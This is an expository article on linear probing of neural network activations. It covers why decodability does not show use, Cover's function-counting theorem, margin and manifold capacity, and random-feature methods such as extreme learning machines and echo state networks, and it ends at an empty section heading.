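# When linear decodability of a concept does not show that a model uses it

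## What a linear probe measures and what is inferred from it

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is a noun, from the numbers a neural network computes as it processes that input. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) lists linear probing among the simplest and most widely used ways to extract a concept from a language model. A probe's accuracy alone does not justify all the conclusions people often draw from it, such as that the network represents the concept, knows about it or acts on it. The network may hold information it never uses, and the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept.

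### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new one. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer. A probe on a language model therefore takes as input the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last.

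Transformer layers add to a running total instead of replacing it. That total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of networks, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention adds its output. Because each step is an addition, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore detect information that layer 4 used but no later layer uses.

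### How researchers train a probe

Take truth as the concept and a language model as the network. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a collection of statements and save the activation h for each, at a chosen layer and token position. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Attach a label y to each activation: 1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false. These labels come from the researcher, and nothing in the model supplies them.
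3. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here p is the probability that the probe gives to "true", w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number. Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the right label.
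4. Score the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

The probe outputs "true" whenever w·h + b is above zero. This rule divides the space of activations with a hyperplane, a flat boundary, so the probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along the direction w. For labels with more than two values, the softmax function replaces σ. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum, and a poor score is rarely due to bad luck in training.

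Step 4 matters because a probe with many weights can memorize its training examples. The choice of score also matters. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which fits probes of this form, reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. On a dataset where 90% of the statements are true, a probe that always predicts "true" has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

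### What Alain and Bengio wanted to measure

The term "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting the network.

Alain and Bengio started from the data processing inequality, which says that if Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. The raw pixels of a photograph therefore already contain all the information the network will have for deciding whether the picture shows a lion. The layers can improve the format of that information. To illustrate this, Alain and Bengio showed the same lion as a hex dump (image data written out as rows of digits and letters) and as an ordinary picture. They noted that the dump held more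 information, but that a human brain can process only the picture in time to escape the lion.

Linear probes trained on successive layers measure how far a network has put information into a form that a linear classifier can read. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block tested, and it rarely rose along the way. They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half. The network learned its task and the training loss gave no sign of a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

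In these experiments the probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to output. The network needed that information to produce its output, and its last layer was itself a linear classifier that read it. But a probe can be trained on any labels, as the paper pointed out, and language researchers had already begun using other kinds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). A model trained to predict the next word never has to output a part of speech or a judgment of whether a statement is true. When a probe is trained on labels like these, it is an open question whether the model needs the information the probe finds.

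### Five claims that rest on one number

Belinkov found that researchers had taken good probe performance as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, its "readability" or its "extractability", often without defining the words, and sometimes as evidence of how a model does its job. Suppose that a truth probe scores 95% on held-out statements. Someone might cite that figure for any of the following:

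1. The truth of a statement is predictable from the activations.
2. It is linearly accessible in them.
3. The network computed it.
4. Later layers use it.
5. The model knows, believes or intends something.

Predictability is a weak property because it requires only that some decoder, however complex, could recover the label better than chance. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the retina as an example in *Use and usability*. Retinal signals carry information about the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could recover that identity.

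A linear probe's score directly measures only whether a concept is linearly accessible in the layer and data tested, under the label wording the researcher chose. That wording can change the score a great deal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a model trained on Othello games. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when they had to distinguish black pieces from white ones, but 99% when they had to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one labeling into the other, so the lower score did not mean that the model failed to represent the board.

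A probe can succeed even if the network did not compute the label, because the input may already contain it. For example, a probe for the word "Paris" would succeed on the first vector, before any layer had run, because the embedding of "Paris" differs from all the others. A label can also become readable as a by-product of processing that serves another purpose. To rule these explanations out, a researcher has to compare the probe's score with the scores of probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

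Whether a network uses information is a further question, and a network can use information that it did not compute. Baker and colleagues classify linear decoding as evidence of potential use only. They give the example of a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the field as a whole is drifting. Parts of the person's nervous system may carry the directions of single dots and of clusters of dots, all of which is potentially useful, but perhaps only some of those signals contribute to the judgment. Baker and colleagues grant that it is reasonable to suppose that relevant, easily decoded information is probably used. The next layer of a network typically begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it could easily extract anything a linear probe can read. But that layer's weights may ignore the probe's direction altogether, and the probe's score would be the same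 if they did.

Claims about knowledge, belief and intent go furthest beyond what a probe measures. Baker and colleagues note that philosophers generally require more for knowledge than a true and relevant internal state, for instance that the agent acquired it in a justified way. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a requirement relevant to belief, which is that a state that represents something must be capable of misrepresenting it. A truth probe is trained on labels that record what is true, so if a model's belief were false, a probe that tracked the belief accurately would be marked wrong.

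### Use as counterfactual dependence

We can define use by splitting the network in two at the activation, as Harding does. The upstream part turns an input x into the activation h(x), and the downstream part, g, turns that activation into the output g(h(x)). The network uses a concept at that point if changing the concept's value inside h(x), while leaving the rest of h(x) alone, would change later computation or output in the way we would expect from that concept. For example, if a model uses truth when it answers questions of the form "Is this statement correct?", then switching the truth value inside the activation should turn its "yes" into "no". The direction of the change matters because overwriting the whole activation with noise would also disturb the answer, but would show only that something in that layer matters. Researchers make such changes with interventions, which are deliberate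 edits to activations while the model runs.

Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between how a representation forms (the path from input to activation) and how it is used (the path from activation to output). They argue that anyone making a claim about either should specify the model, location, feature and input distribution. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can answer every failed test by saying that the claim was about another layer or feature.

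Whether a model uses a concept depends on the behavior and the inputs being considered. Harding accounts for this by defining a task as a finite set of inputs together with a measure of output quality. An experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), which Belinkov describes, shows why this is needed. They trained a probe to predict whether a sentence calls for a singular or a plural verb, then used the probe to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment had little effect on the model's performance on ordinary text, but it improved performance on sentences that specifically test subject-verb agreement.

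### A network with two hidden units

A very small network can show that a concept may be decodable without being used. Its hidden layer has two units, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and its output is 1·x1 + 0·x2 = x1.

A probe trained to predict x2 from the pair (x1, x2) can use weights w = (0, 10) and bias b = −5. It then gives x2 = 1 a probability of σ(5) ≈ 0.993 when x2 is 1 and σ(−5) ≈ 0.007 when x2 is 0, so it classifies every input correctly, including those outside the training set. Yet setting x2 to 0 everywhere changes no outputs, while setting x1 to 0 changes the output on every input where x1 was 1. A probe for x1 would also be 100% accurate, so probe accuracy does not distinguish x1, which determines the output, from x2, which has no effect on it.

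*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this kind in which the unused information looks much more important. Its network adds three digits, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, a second holds i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A person would probably add 1 and 2 first and then add 3, and that intermediate sum can be decoded perfectly from the network with a probe. Changing the first unit from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6, so the network does not add in the same two steps, even though the probe result would suggest that it does.

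In networks this small, the output weights show whether the model uses the concept. This check isn't available in a large model, and the probe's own weights are a poor guide. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recurring components) to break down the direction of a probe for true and false statements into features. The features that aligned best with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's behavior. Selecting features by their activity as well as their alignment flipped the behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

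### When the probe reads something else

So far the probe for x2 has at least been reading x2. Suppose now that the two units agree on 90% of inputs, and that the researcher records activations at a place where only x1 is present. The researcher still labels every example with the value of x2. The best the probe can do is to guess that x2 equals x1. Over 100 typical inputs, the result looks like this:

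| x1 | x2 | Number of inputs | Probe's guess for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 1 (right) |
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 (wrong) |

The probe for x2 scores 90% even though it reads only x1, because the two units agree on 90 of the 100 inputs. Its balanced accuracy is also 90%. Held-out data from the same source won't expose the problem, because the units agree just as often there. Removing the probe's direction changes the network's output because that direction is x1, but a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network uses x2. The problem is visible only on the ten inputs where the units differ, all of which the probe gets wrong.

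The same thing can happen in a milder form when both units are present. If they agree on every training example, a standard fit that penalizes large weights will split the weight equally between them. The probe is then perfect on the training data and on any held-out data where the units also always agree, but it does no better than chance on inputs where they differ.

A property that correlates with the intended label in this way is a confound. Confounds are common in real datasets. Barez and colleagues mention that a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, so a probe for nouns might partly be measuring how common a word is. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes meant to detect malicious requests to a language model. One of them, on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, scored 98.8% on held-out requests from the dataset it was trained on. On HarmBench, a different collection of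 harmful requests, it scored 7.5%, which means that it classified more than nine in ten of them as harmless. The held-out score did not indicate that this would happen. Such a drop is what one would expect if the probe had learned the phrasing of one dataset, although the model might instead encode harmfulness differently for different kinds of request.

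## Cover's theorem: how many labelings a hyperplane can separate

A linear probe can classify all of its training examples correctly even if the labels came from coin tosses. Whether it can depends mainly on the number of examples and the number of activation dimensions. The information theorist Thomas Cover published the exact relationship in 1965, after setting out the argument in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force.

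### The theorem

A dichotomy of N points in d-dimensional space assigns each point one of two labels, so there are 2^N dichotomies. A dichotomy is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the points with one label on one side and all the rest on the other. The theorem concerns hyperplanes through the origin, which correspond to probes without a bias. Such a probe, with weight vector w, gives a point x one label if w·x > 0 and the other if w·x < 0.

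The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). In the plane, this rules out two points on the same line through the origin. Random points from a Gaussian distribution satisfy the condition with probability 1. The number of separable dichotomies is then

C(N, d) = 2 · [binomial(N−1, 0) + binomial(N−1, 1) + … + binomial(N−1, d−1)]

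where binomial(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The arrangement of the points makes no difference to the count as long as they are in general position.

For three points in the plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 dichotomies. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) illustrates this case by drawing the possible weight vectors w. Each point x defines a line, w·x = 0, and the label of x switches when w crosses that line. The three lines cut the plane into six wedges, and all the weight vectors in a wedge produce the same dichotomy. Ludwig Schläfli had already counted regions of this kind in the nineteenth century, and Cover credits him with the original proof.

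### Adding one point

The derivation, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out in two pages, starts with N points and adds one more. Each separable dichotomy of the old points then falls under one of two cases:

1. Some hyperplane that separates the old points passes exactly through the new point. A tiny tilt in one direction puts the new point on one side, and a tiny tilt the other way puts it on the other side. No old point changes sides, because none of them lies on the hyperplane. This dichotomy therefore becomes two.
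2. No separating hyperplane passes through the new point. All of them must then have it on the same side, since moving gradually from one separating hyperplane to another would otherwise cross it. This dichotomy remains one.

The new total is the old total plus the number of dichotomies in case 1. A hyperplane through the new point has to satisfy one extra equation, which leaves its weight vector only d − 1 dimensions in which to vary. The number of dichotomies in case 1 is therefore the number that N points have in d − 1 dimensions:

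C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single point has two dichotomies in any space of at least one dimension, and nothing is separable in zero dimensions. These starting values determine the rest:

| N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All dichotomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
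| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |

For d = 2 and above, each entry is the sum of the entry above it and that entry's left neighbor, so 14 = 8 + 6. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives the formula from this rule by counting paths. Going back from N points to one takes N − 1 steps, and each step either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. Exactly binomial(N−1, k) paths lower it k times. A path contributes 2 if it ends with at least one dimension left, so the sum stops at k = d − 1.

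### Two points per dimension

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the fraction of dichotomies that are separable. This fraction equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is at most d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so the probability is 1 and every dichotomy is separable. At N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so getting at most d − 1 heads is exactly as likely as getting at least d, and half of the dichotomies are separable. As N grows further, the fraction falls toward zero.

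The fall is steeper in higher dimensions, because the share of heads in a long run of tosses stays closer to one half:

| Dimensions | Separable at N = 1.8d | At N = 2d | At N = 2.2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.001% |

Cover therefore proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, which is two random patterns per adjustable weight. If randomly labeled points arrive one at a time, the number that a hyperplane can separate before the first failure has a mean and median of 2d.

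### The four corners of a square

Most probes have a bias b. Cover includes it by replacing each point x with the longer vector (1, x), so that b becomes the weight on the constant 1. This adds one dimension, and the count becomes C(N, d+1). General position now means that no d + 1 points share a hyperplane, so in the plane no three points can lie on a line.

The corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), meet this condition, so a line can separate C(4, 3) = 14 of their 16 labelings. Two of the 14 give every corner the same label, eight single out one corner, and four separate one side of the square from the opposite side. The two exceptions are the labelings in which diagonally opposite corners match. One is XOR, which is true when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and the other is its negation. A probe for XOR would need weights that satisfy four inequalities:

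- b < 0, for (0,0)
- w1 + b > 0, for (1,0)
- w2 + b > 0, for (0,1)
- w1 + w2 + b < 0, for (1,1)

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, while adding the first and fourth gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0, so the four can't all hold. The same argument with every inequality reversed rules out the negation.

Adding the product x1x2 as a third feature turns the corners into (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), which do not lie in one plane. With the bias, they give four linearly independent vectors in four dimensions, so all 16 labelings are separable. For XOR, the score x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 − 0.5 is 0.5 at the two corners where XOR is true and −0.5 at the other two.

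Cover proved the theorem for any features computed from the original points, provided the resulting vectors are in general position. For a probe on a language model, the layers below the probe compute those features. These layers need not have learned anything about the label, since even random nonlinear features can replace the product here.

### A probe with more dimensions than examples

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes truth probes of a realistic size. The data were two sets of 1,500 statements, one about cities and one with negated versions. The probes were logistic regressions trained on 80% of each set, or 2,400 statements in all, with the other 600 held out. The activations came from Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions.

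With a bias, d is 5,121, so N is less than half of d. If the activations are in general position, all 2^2400 labelings, a number with more than 700 digits, are separable. This also follows from ordinary algebra. Choosing a score for each statement gives 2,400 linear equations in 5,121 unknown weights, and independent linear equations always have a solution when there are more unknowns than equations. A probe could therefore fit the truth of the statements perfectly, but it could fit arbitrary labels equally well, such as coin tosses or whether each statement's line number in the file is prime.

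Somewhat more data would not change this. With 10,000 statements in general position, about 99% of labelings would still be separable. With 11,000, just past the capacity of 10,242, fewer than one in a trillion would be. Researchers still train probes well below this capacity. For example, *Before the Choice* (2026) used 2,625 training examples with 5,376-dimensional activations.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, explain that logistic regression has no best-fitting weights when a hyperplane separates the training data. Multiplying the hyperplane's w and b by ten leaves every classification the same but moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which lowers the loss, and this can be repeated without limit. To get finite weights, a researcher has to penalize large ones or stop training early.

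For large datasets with balanced random labels, Cover's result puts the threshold for linear separation at two examples per dimension. Candès and Sur proved that for Gaussian data the threshold is higher if the labels are unbalanced or depend on the features. If 90% of the labels are the same, separation is likely up to about four examples per dimension, so perfect training accuracy is easier to reach on an unbalanced dataset.

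### Fitting is not generalizing

The theorem is about fitting a fixed set of points. When labels are assigned by coin toss, the labels of the training statements contain no information about the labels of new ones, so a probe that has memorized the training labels will average 50% accuracy on held-out data.

Two recent experiments confirm that probes trained on random labels don't generalize. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models. The probes' average balanced accuracy on held-out data was 47.8–48.6%, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%. Probes of the same kind reached at least 99% when distinguishing real images from noise. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes classified the state of the evidence available to a model into three categories. Across 13 models, their accuracy was 69–91% with the real labels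 and averaged 33.2% with shuffled labels, which is chance for three categories.

However, the first of these experiments did not test memorization. Its probes used activations compressed to 128 dimensions, with about 800 training examples per round. That is more than six examples per dimension, so Cover's count implies that a hyperplane could separate almost none of the random labelings, even on the training data.

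Cover also asked when the training data determine the label of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training data put it on one side and some put it on the other. This is case 1 of the derivation, so for a random separable dichotomy the probability of ambiguity is C(N, d−1)/C(N, d). In Häberle and Bölcskei's restatement for high dimensions, this probability is close to 1 up to N = 2d and then falls as 1/(N/d − 1). Half of new points are still ambiguous at three examples per dimension, and a tenth are at eleven.

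For the probe with 2,400 statements, every new statement in general position is ambiguous. Whatever the training labels are, some probe that fits them perfectly would classify the new statement as true, and another would classify it as false. If such a probe does well on held-out statements, its accuracy must come from factors that Cover deliberately left out, namely the tendency of points in the same category to cluster and the tendency of training algorithms to place the hyperplane midway between the categories. High held-out accuracy is therefore evidence of a real relationship between activations and labels, unlike high training accuracy in this regime.

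How much of that relationship a probe finds depends on how much training data it has. On one control task in *Before the Choice*, the probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852. Even the largest set had far fewer examples than the activations had dimensions. A low held-out score may therefore mean only that the probe had too few training examples.

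Small datasets can also push held-out accuracy below chance. In the LessWrong discussion, truth probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights scored below chance, probably because the training and held-out statements came from one small, balanced collection. Suppose ten statements mention India and five are true. If all five true statements and three false ones land in the training set, a probe may learn that "India" goes with "true", and it will then misclassify the two remaining statements, which are both false.

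### When points are not in general position

Real activations may not meet the theorem's main condition. Suppose every statement ends with a period and a researcher probes the period's embedding, before the first layer runs. In a model that does not add position information to its embeddings, this vector is the same for every statement. Only two labelings are separable, all true and all false, however many dimensions the vector has.

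Milder alignments remove fewer labelings. For example, suppose one of four points in the plane is midway between two others and the fourth is off their line. If the two endpoints have the same label, the midpoint must have it too for a line to separate the labels. This rules out four of the 16 labelings and leaves 12, compared with 14 for the corners of a square.

Häberle and Bölcskei proved bounds for any such arrangement. Let r be the number of dimensions the points span, and let s be the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s is at least 1 and smaller than r, the number of separable dichotomies lies between C(N, s) and C(N, r). In the midpoint example, with the bias included, s = 2 and r = 3, so the bounds are 8 and 14, and the true count is 12.

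They also argue that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. For a dataset made of several such structures, the capacity is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the one that spans the fewest. If all activations lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, a probe without a bias would have a capacity of 200, even if the activations had 5,120 entries. Curvature can raise the capacity because a curved surface may span many more dimensions than it has.

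Still, the threshold of two points per dimension is not limited to ideal random data. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) argues that results of this kind, derived for Gaussian data, are relevant well beyond it. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a researcher can check the condition directly. With a constant 1 appended to each, the 2,400 activations only need to be linearly independent, which is true if the matrix of these vectors has rank 2,400.

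### Margin

A dichotomy counts as separable even if the hyperplane passes very close to some of the points. The distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point is called the margin. If the margin is small, a slight change in the activation may change the classifier's output.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, use a formula by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner for the capacity at a required margin κ. For random Gaussian points with random labels, the largest number of points per dimension, α, satisfies

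1/α(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ

where φ is the standard normal density and κ is in units of the standard deviation of the points along any one direction. At κ = 0 the integral is 1/2, which gives Cover's two points per dimension. Capacity falls to about 0.52 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 2, and for large margins it is roughly 1/κ².

By this formula, a typical random labeling of 2,400 Gaussian points in 5,120 dimensions would be separable with a margin of about 1.1 standard deviations. A wide margin on the training data therefore doesn't prove that the labels are meaningful. But real activations often vary much more along some directions than others. An arbitrary labeling may then be separable only by using directions along which the activations hardly vary, and its margin would be much smaller.

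### From points to manifolds

A useful probe has to classify sets of activations, not only isolated points. Photographs of one dog from different angles produce such a set, as do different wordings of one statement. Chung and colleagues call each such set a manifold and ask how many manifolds a hyperplane can separate when each has to lie entirely on one side.

Suppose that each manifold varies in D directions. If the manifolds are small enough to treat as points, Cover's limit of two manifolds per dimension applies. If they instead extend without limit in all D directions, the weight vector must be perpendicular to every one of those directions, or the score would change sign somewhere on the manifold. With P manifolds, this leaves d − PD of the d dimensions for separating them. Applying Cover's limit to those dimensions gives P = 2(d − PD), so P/d = 2/(1 + 2D). The capacity for manifolds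 of intermediate size lies between these two values.

For manifolds with D = 10 in 5,120 dimensions, the capacity is between about 490 and 10,240. To narrow this range, Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and dimension for each manifold, based on the points that constrain the best separating hyperplane. Balls with that radius and dimension have about the same capacity as the original manifolds.

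Manifolds also create an exception to the rule that random labels give chance accuracy on held-out data. A researcher might toss a coin once per statement, give the resulting label to all of its paraphrases, and then split those paraphrases between the training and held-out sets. A probe that has memorized each statement's label can then score well on the held-out paraphrases.

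## Why random, untrained features can be read out accurately

If the input already carries the relevant information in a simple enough form, a layer of random weights can pass it on, and a linear probe on that layer will do well on new inputs too. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that a network's activations are related to the labels, but not that training created the relationship. The outputs of such a fixed layer are called random features, and only the readout on top of them is trained. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, trace this way of building classifiers to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron machine of the 1950s.

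### Extreme learning machines

An extreme learning machine is a network with one random hidden layer and a trained readout. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, build one from N training inputs x_1, …, x_N in three steps:

1. Draw a weight vector w_i and a bias b_i at random for each hidden unit, and never change them.
2. Compute the hidden matrix H, which has one row per training input and one column per hidden unit. The entry in row j and column i is g(w_i·x_j + b_i), where g is a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid σ.
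3. Compute the readout weights v = H†T, where T lists the targets (for example, 1 and −1 for two categories) and H† is the pseudoinverse of H.

The pseudoinverse gives the weights that minimize the squared error between Hv and T. If several sets of weights do equally well, it gives the one with the smallest norm. Step 3 therefore trains a linear probe on the hidden layer, using squared error instead of logistic loss.

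Huang and colleagues proved that H is invertible with probability 1 if there are as many hidden units as training inputs, the inputs are all different and g is infinitely differentiable. The readout can then fit any training targets exactly. The theorem needs another condition on g, because it fails for polynomials. If g(z) = z, for example, the rank of H is at most the input dimension plus one. The sigmoid does not have this problem. Like Cover's count, the result is only about fitting the training data.

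The method also works on new data, which the theorem does not explain. In one test, Huang and colleagues used 54 attributes of small plots of land to distinguish one type of forest cover from six others. With 200 random hidden units and 100,000 training examples, the readout was 92.35% accurate on the training data and 90.21% on 481,012 new plots. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that took hundreds of times longer to train, scored 89.90% on the new plots. Memorization can't account for these figures, since 200 random features can separate only about 400 randomly labeled examples.

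On a smaller task, diagnosing diabetes, a network with 20 random hidden units reached 77.57% accuracy on held-out patients. A network of the same size with trained hidden weights was more accurate on its training data (86.63% against 78.68%) but less accurate on held-out patients (74.73%).

Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on “The Extreme Learning Machine”*, argued that the method was not new and did not need a new name. Broomhead and Lowe had fixed the hidden units of a network and solved for the readout by pseudoinverse in 1988. Pao and colleagues had later proposed networks with random hidden units that differed from the extreme learning machine only in having extra direct connections from input to output. Huang replied in the same issue that Broomhead and Lowe had randomized only some of the hidden parameters, and had studied fitting given data points rather than approximating any continuous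 function. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that Tamura and Tateishi, and Huang in earlier work, had already proved the interpolation theorem for random sigmoid units.

### Random kitchen sinks

Random features generalize because they preserve similarity between inputs. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures this similarity. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. A kernel machine gives a new input x the score

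f(x) = c_1 k(x_1, x) + … + c_N k(x_N, x)

This is a weighted vote of the training examples in which those most similar to x count most.

Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, showed that a linear readout of random features can compute nearly the same score. For the Gaussian kernel, draw D vectors ω_1, …, ω_D from a standard normal distribution. Let z(x) be the list of 2D numbers cos(ω_j·x)/√D and sin(ω_j·x)/√D. The formula for the cosine of a difference then gives

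z(x)·z(y) = (1/D) · [cos(ω_1·(x − y)) + … + cos(ω_D·(x − y))]

Each cosine has mean k(x, y), so the average approaches k(x, y) as D grows. For a given pair of inputs, the probability that they differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2). With D = 5,000 and ε = 0.05, this bound is less than 0.4%. If the readout weights are w = c_1 z(x_1) + … + c_N z(x_N), then w·z(x) is close to f(x). The readout therefore does well on new inputs whenever similar inputs tend to have the same label, even though the features do not depend on the labels.

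How accurately random features can be read out depends on the task and the type of feature. On Adult, a benchmark with 32,000 training examples, a linear readout of 500 waves with random frequencies had a test error of 14.9%, compared with 15.1% for an exact support vector machine. On forest cover data, 5,000 such waves gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine. Rahimi and Recht matched the 2.2% with a different type of random feature, which records the cell each input falls into on randomly shifted grids. They explain that these grid features suit tasks that need a lot of memorization, while smooth waves suit interpolation.

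In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht extended the argument to any bounded feature φ(x; w) whose parameters w come from a probability distribution p. They considered targets that are themselves mixtures of such features:

f(x) = ∫ a(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |a(w)| ≤ C·p(w) for every w

The constant C limits the target's weight on features that random draws rarely produce. Suppose we draw K features at random and give feature k the weight a(w_k)/(K·p(w_k)). The weighted sum is an average of K random terms, each with mean f(x), so its typical error is at most C/√K.

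A readout has to find good weights from data, which adds a second source of error. Rahimi and Recht proved that, with m training examples, the readout's loss on new inputs is very likely to exceed the lowest loss possible within this class of functions by no more than an amount proportional to

C · (1/√m + 1/√K)

Any target in the class therefore becomes linearly readable with enough features and examples, though the numbers required can be enormous. If C is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many of each.

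### Echo state networks

Random weights can also keep a record of a sequence. In reservoir computing, a recurrent network with fixed weights, called the reservoir, updates its state whenever a new input arrives, and researchers train only a readout of that state. The most common kind of reservoir is the echo state network. Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, give its general update rule, which is as follows for a state h(n) and an input u(n) at step n:

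h(n) = (1 − α)·h(n−1) + α·tanh(γ·W·h(n−1) + β·W_in·u(n))

W and W_in are fixed matrices, usually random. The numbers γ and β scale the feedback and the input, and tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The leak rate α sets how fast the state changes. At α = 1, the new values replace the old state. At α = 0.1, 90% of the old state carries over directly at each step, which leaves about 35% of it after ten steps.

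A small reservoir without the tanh shows how past inputs stay readable. It has four units in a ring, with α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. At each step, each unit's value is halved and passed to the next unit, and the new input is added to unit 1. If the inputs are 8, then 4, then 6, the units end up holding 6, 2, 2 and 0. Unit 3 now holds a quarter of the first input, so a readout that multiplies unit 3 by four recovers that input exactly. A probe for "the input two steps ago" would be perfect at this point, though nobody trained the network to remember anything. On longer sequences, old inputs travel around the ring and mix with new ones, so recovery becomes approximate.

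Random reservoirs store past inputs in a less orderly way, but a linear readout can still recover them. Kleyko and colleagues give each symbol in an alphabet a random vector of 1s and −1s, and such vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. If W is a random rotation, the state contains the vector for the symbol from d steps ago, rotated d times. A readout can reverse the d rotations and pick the symbol whose vector matches best. Its weights can be calculated from W and W_in, so the readout needs no training either.

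A reservoir has the echo state property if its state eventually depends only on its past inputs, with older inputs mattering less, and no longer on its starting state. To achieve this, designers usually keep the spectral radius of the recurrent matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) below 1. In a linear reservoir with α = 1, an input from k steps ago affects the current state through k multiplications by γW, so its influence dies out if the spectral radius of γW is below 1. The ring above has a spectral radius of 0.5, and a value closer to 1 would give it a longer memory.

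With tanh included, a spectral radius below 1 is a rule of thumb that does not guarantee the property. Boutaib (2024), in *Separation capacity of linear reservoirs with random connectivity matrix*, questions whether the usual stability argument applies when W is random, and instead calculates how far apart a linear reservoir's states are, on average, after two different input sequences. For large reservoirs of N units with independent Gaussian weights, scaling the weights by 1/√N gave the best separation, in line with common practice. Separation worsened for longer sequences, so a fixed random network does not keep the whole past equally readable.

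### Random encoders for sentences

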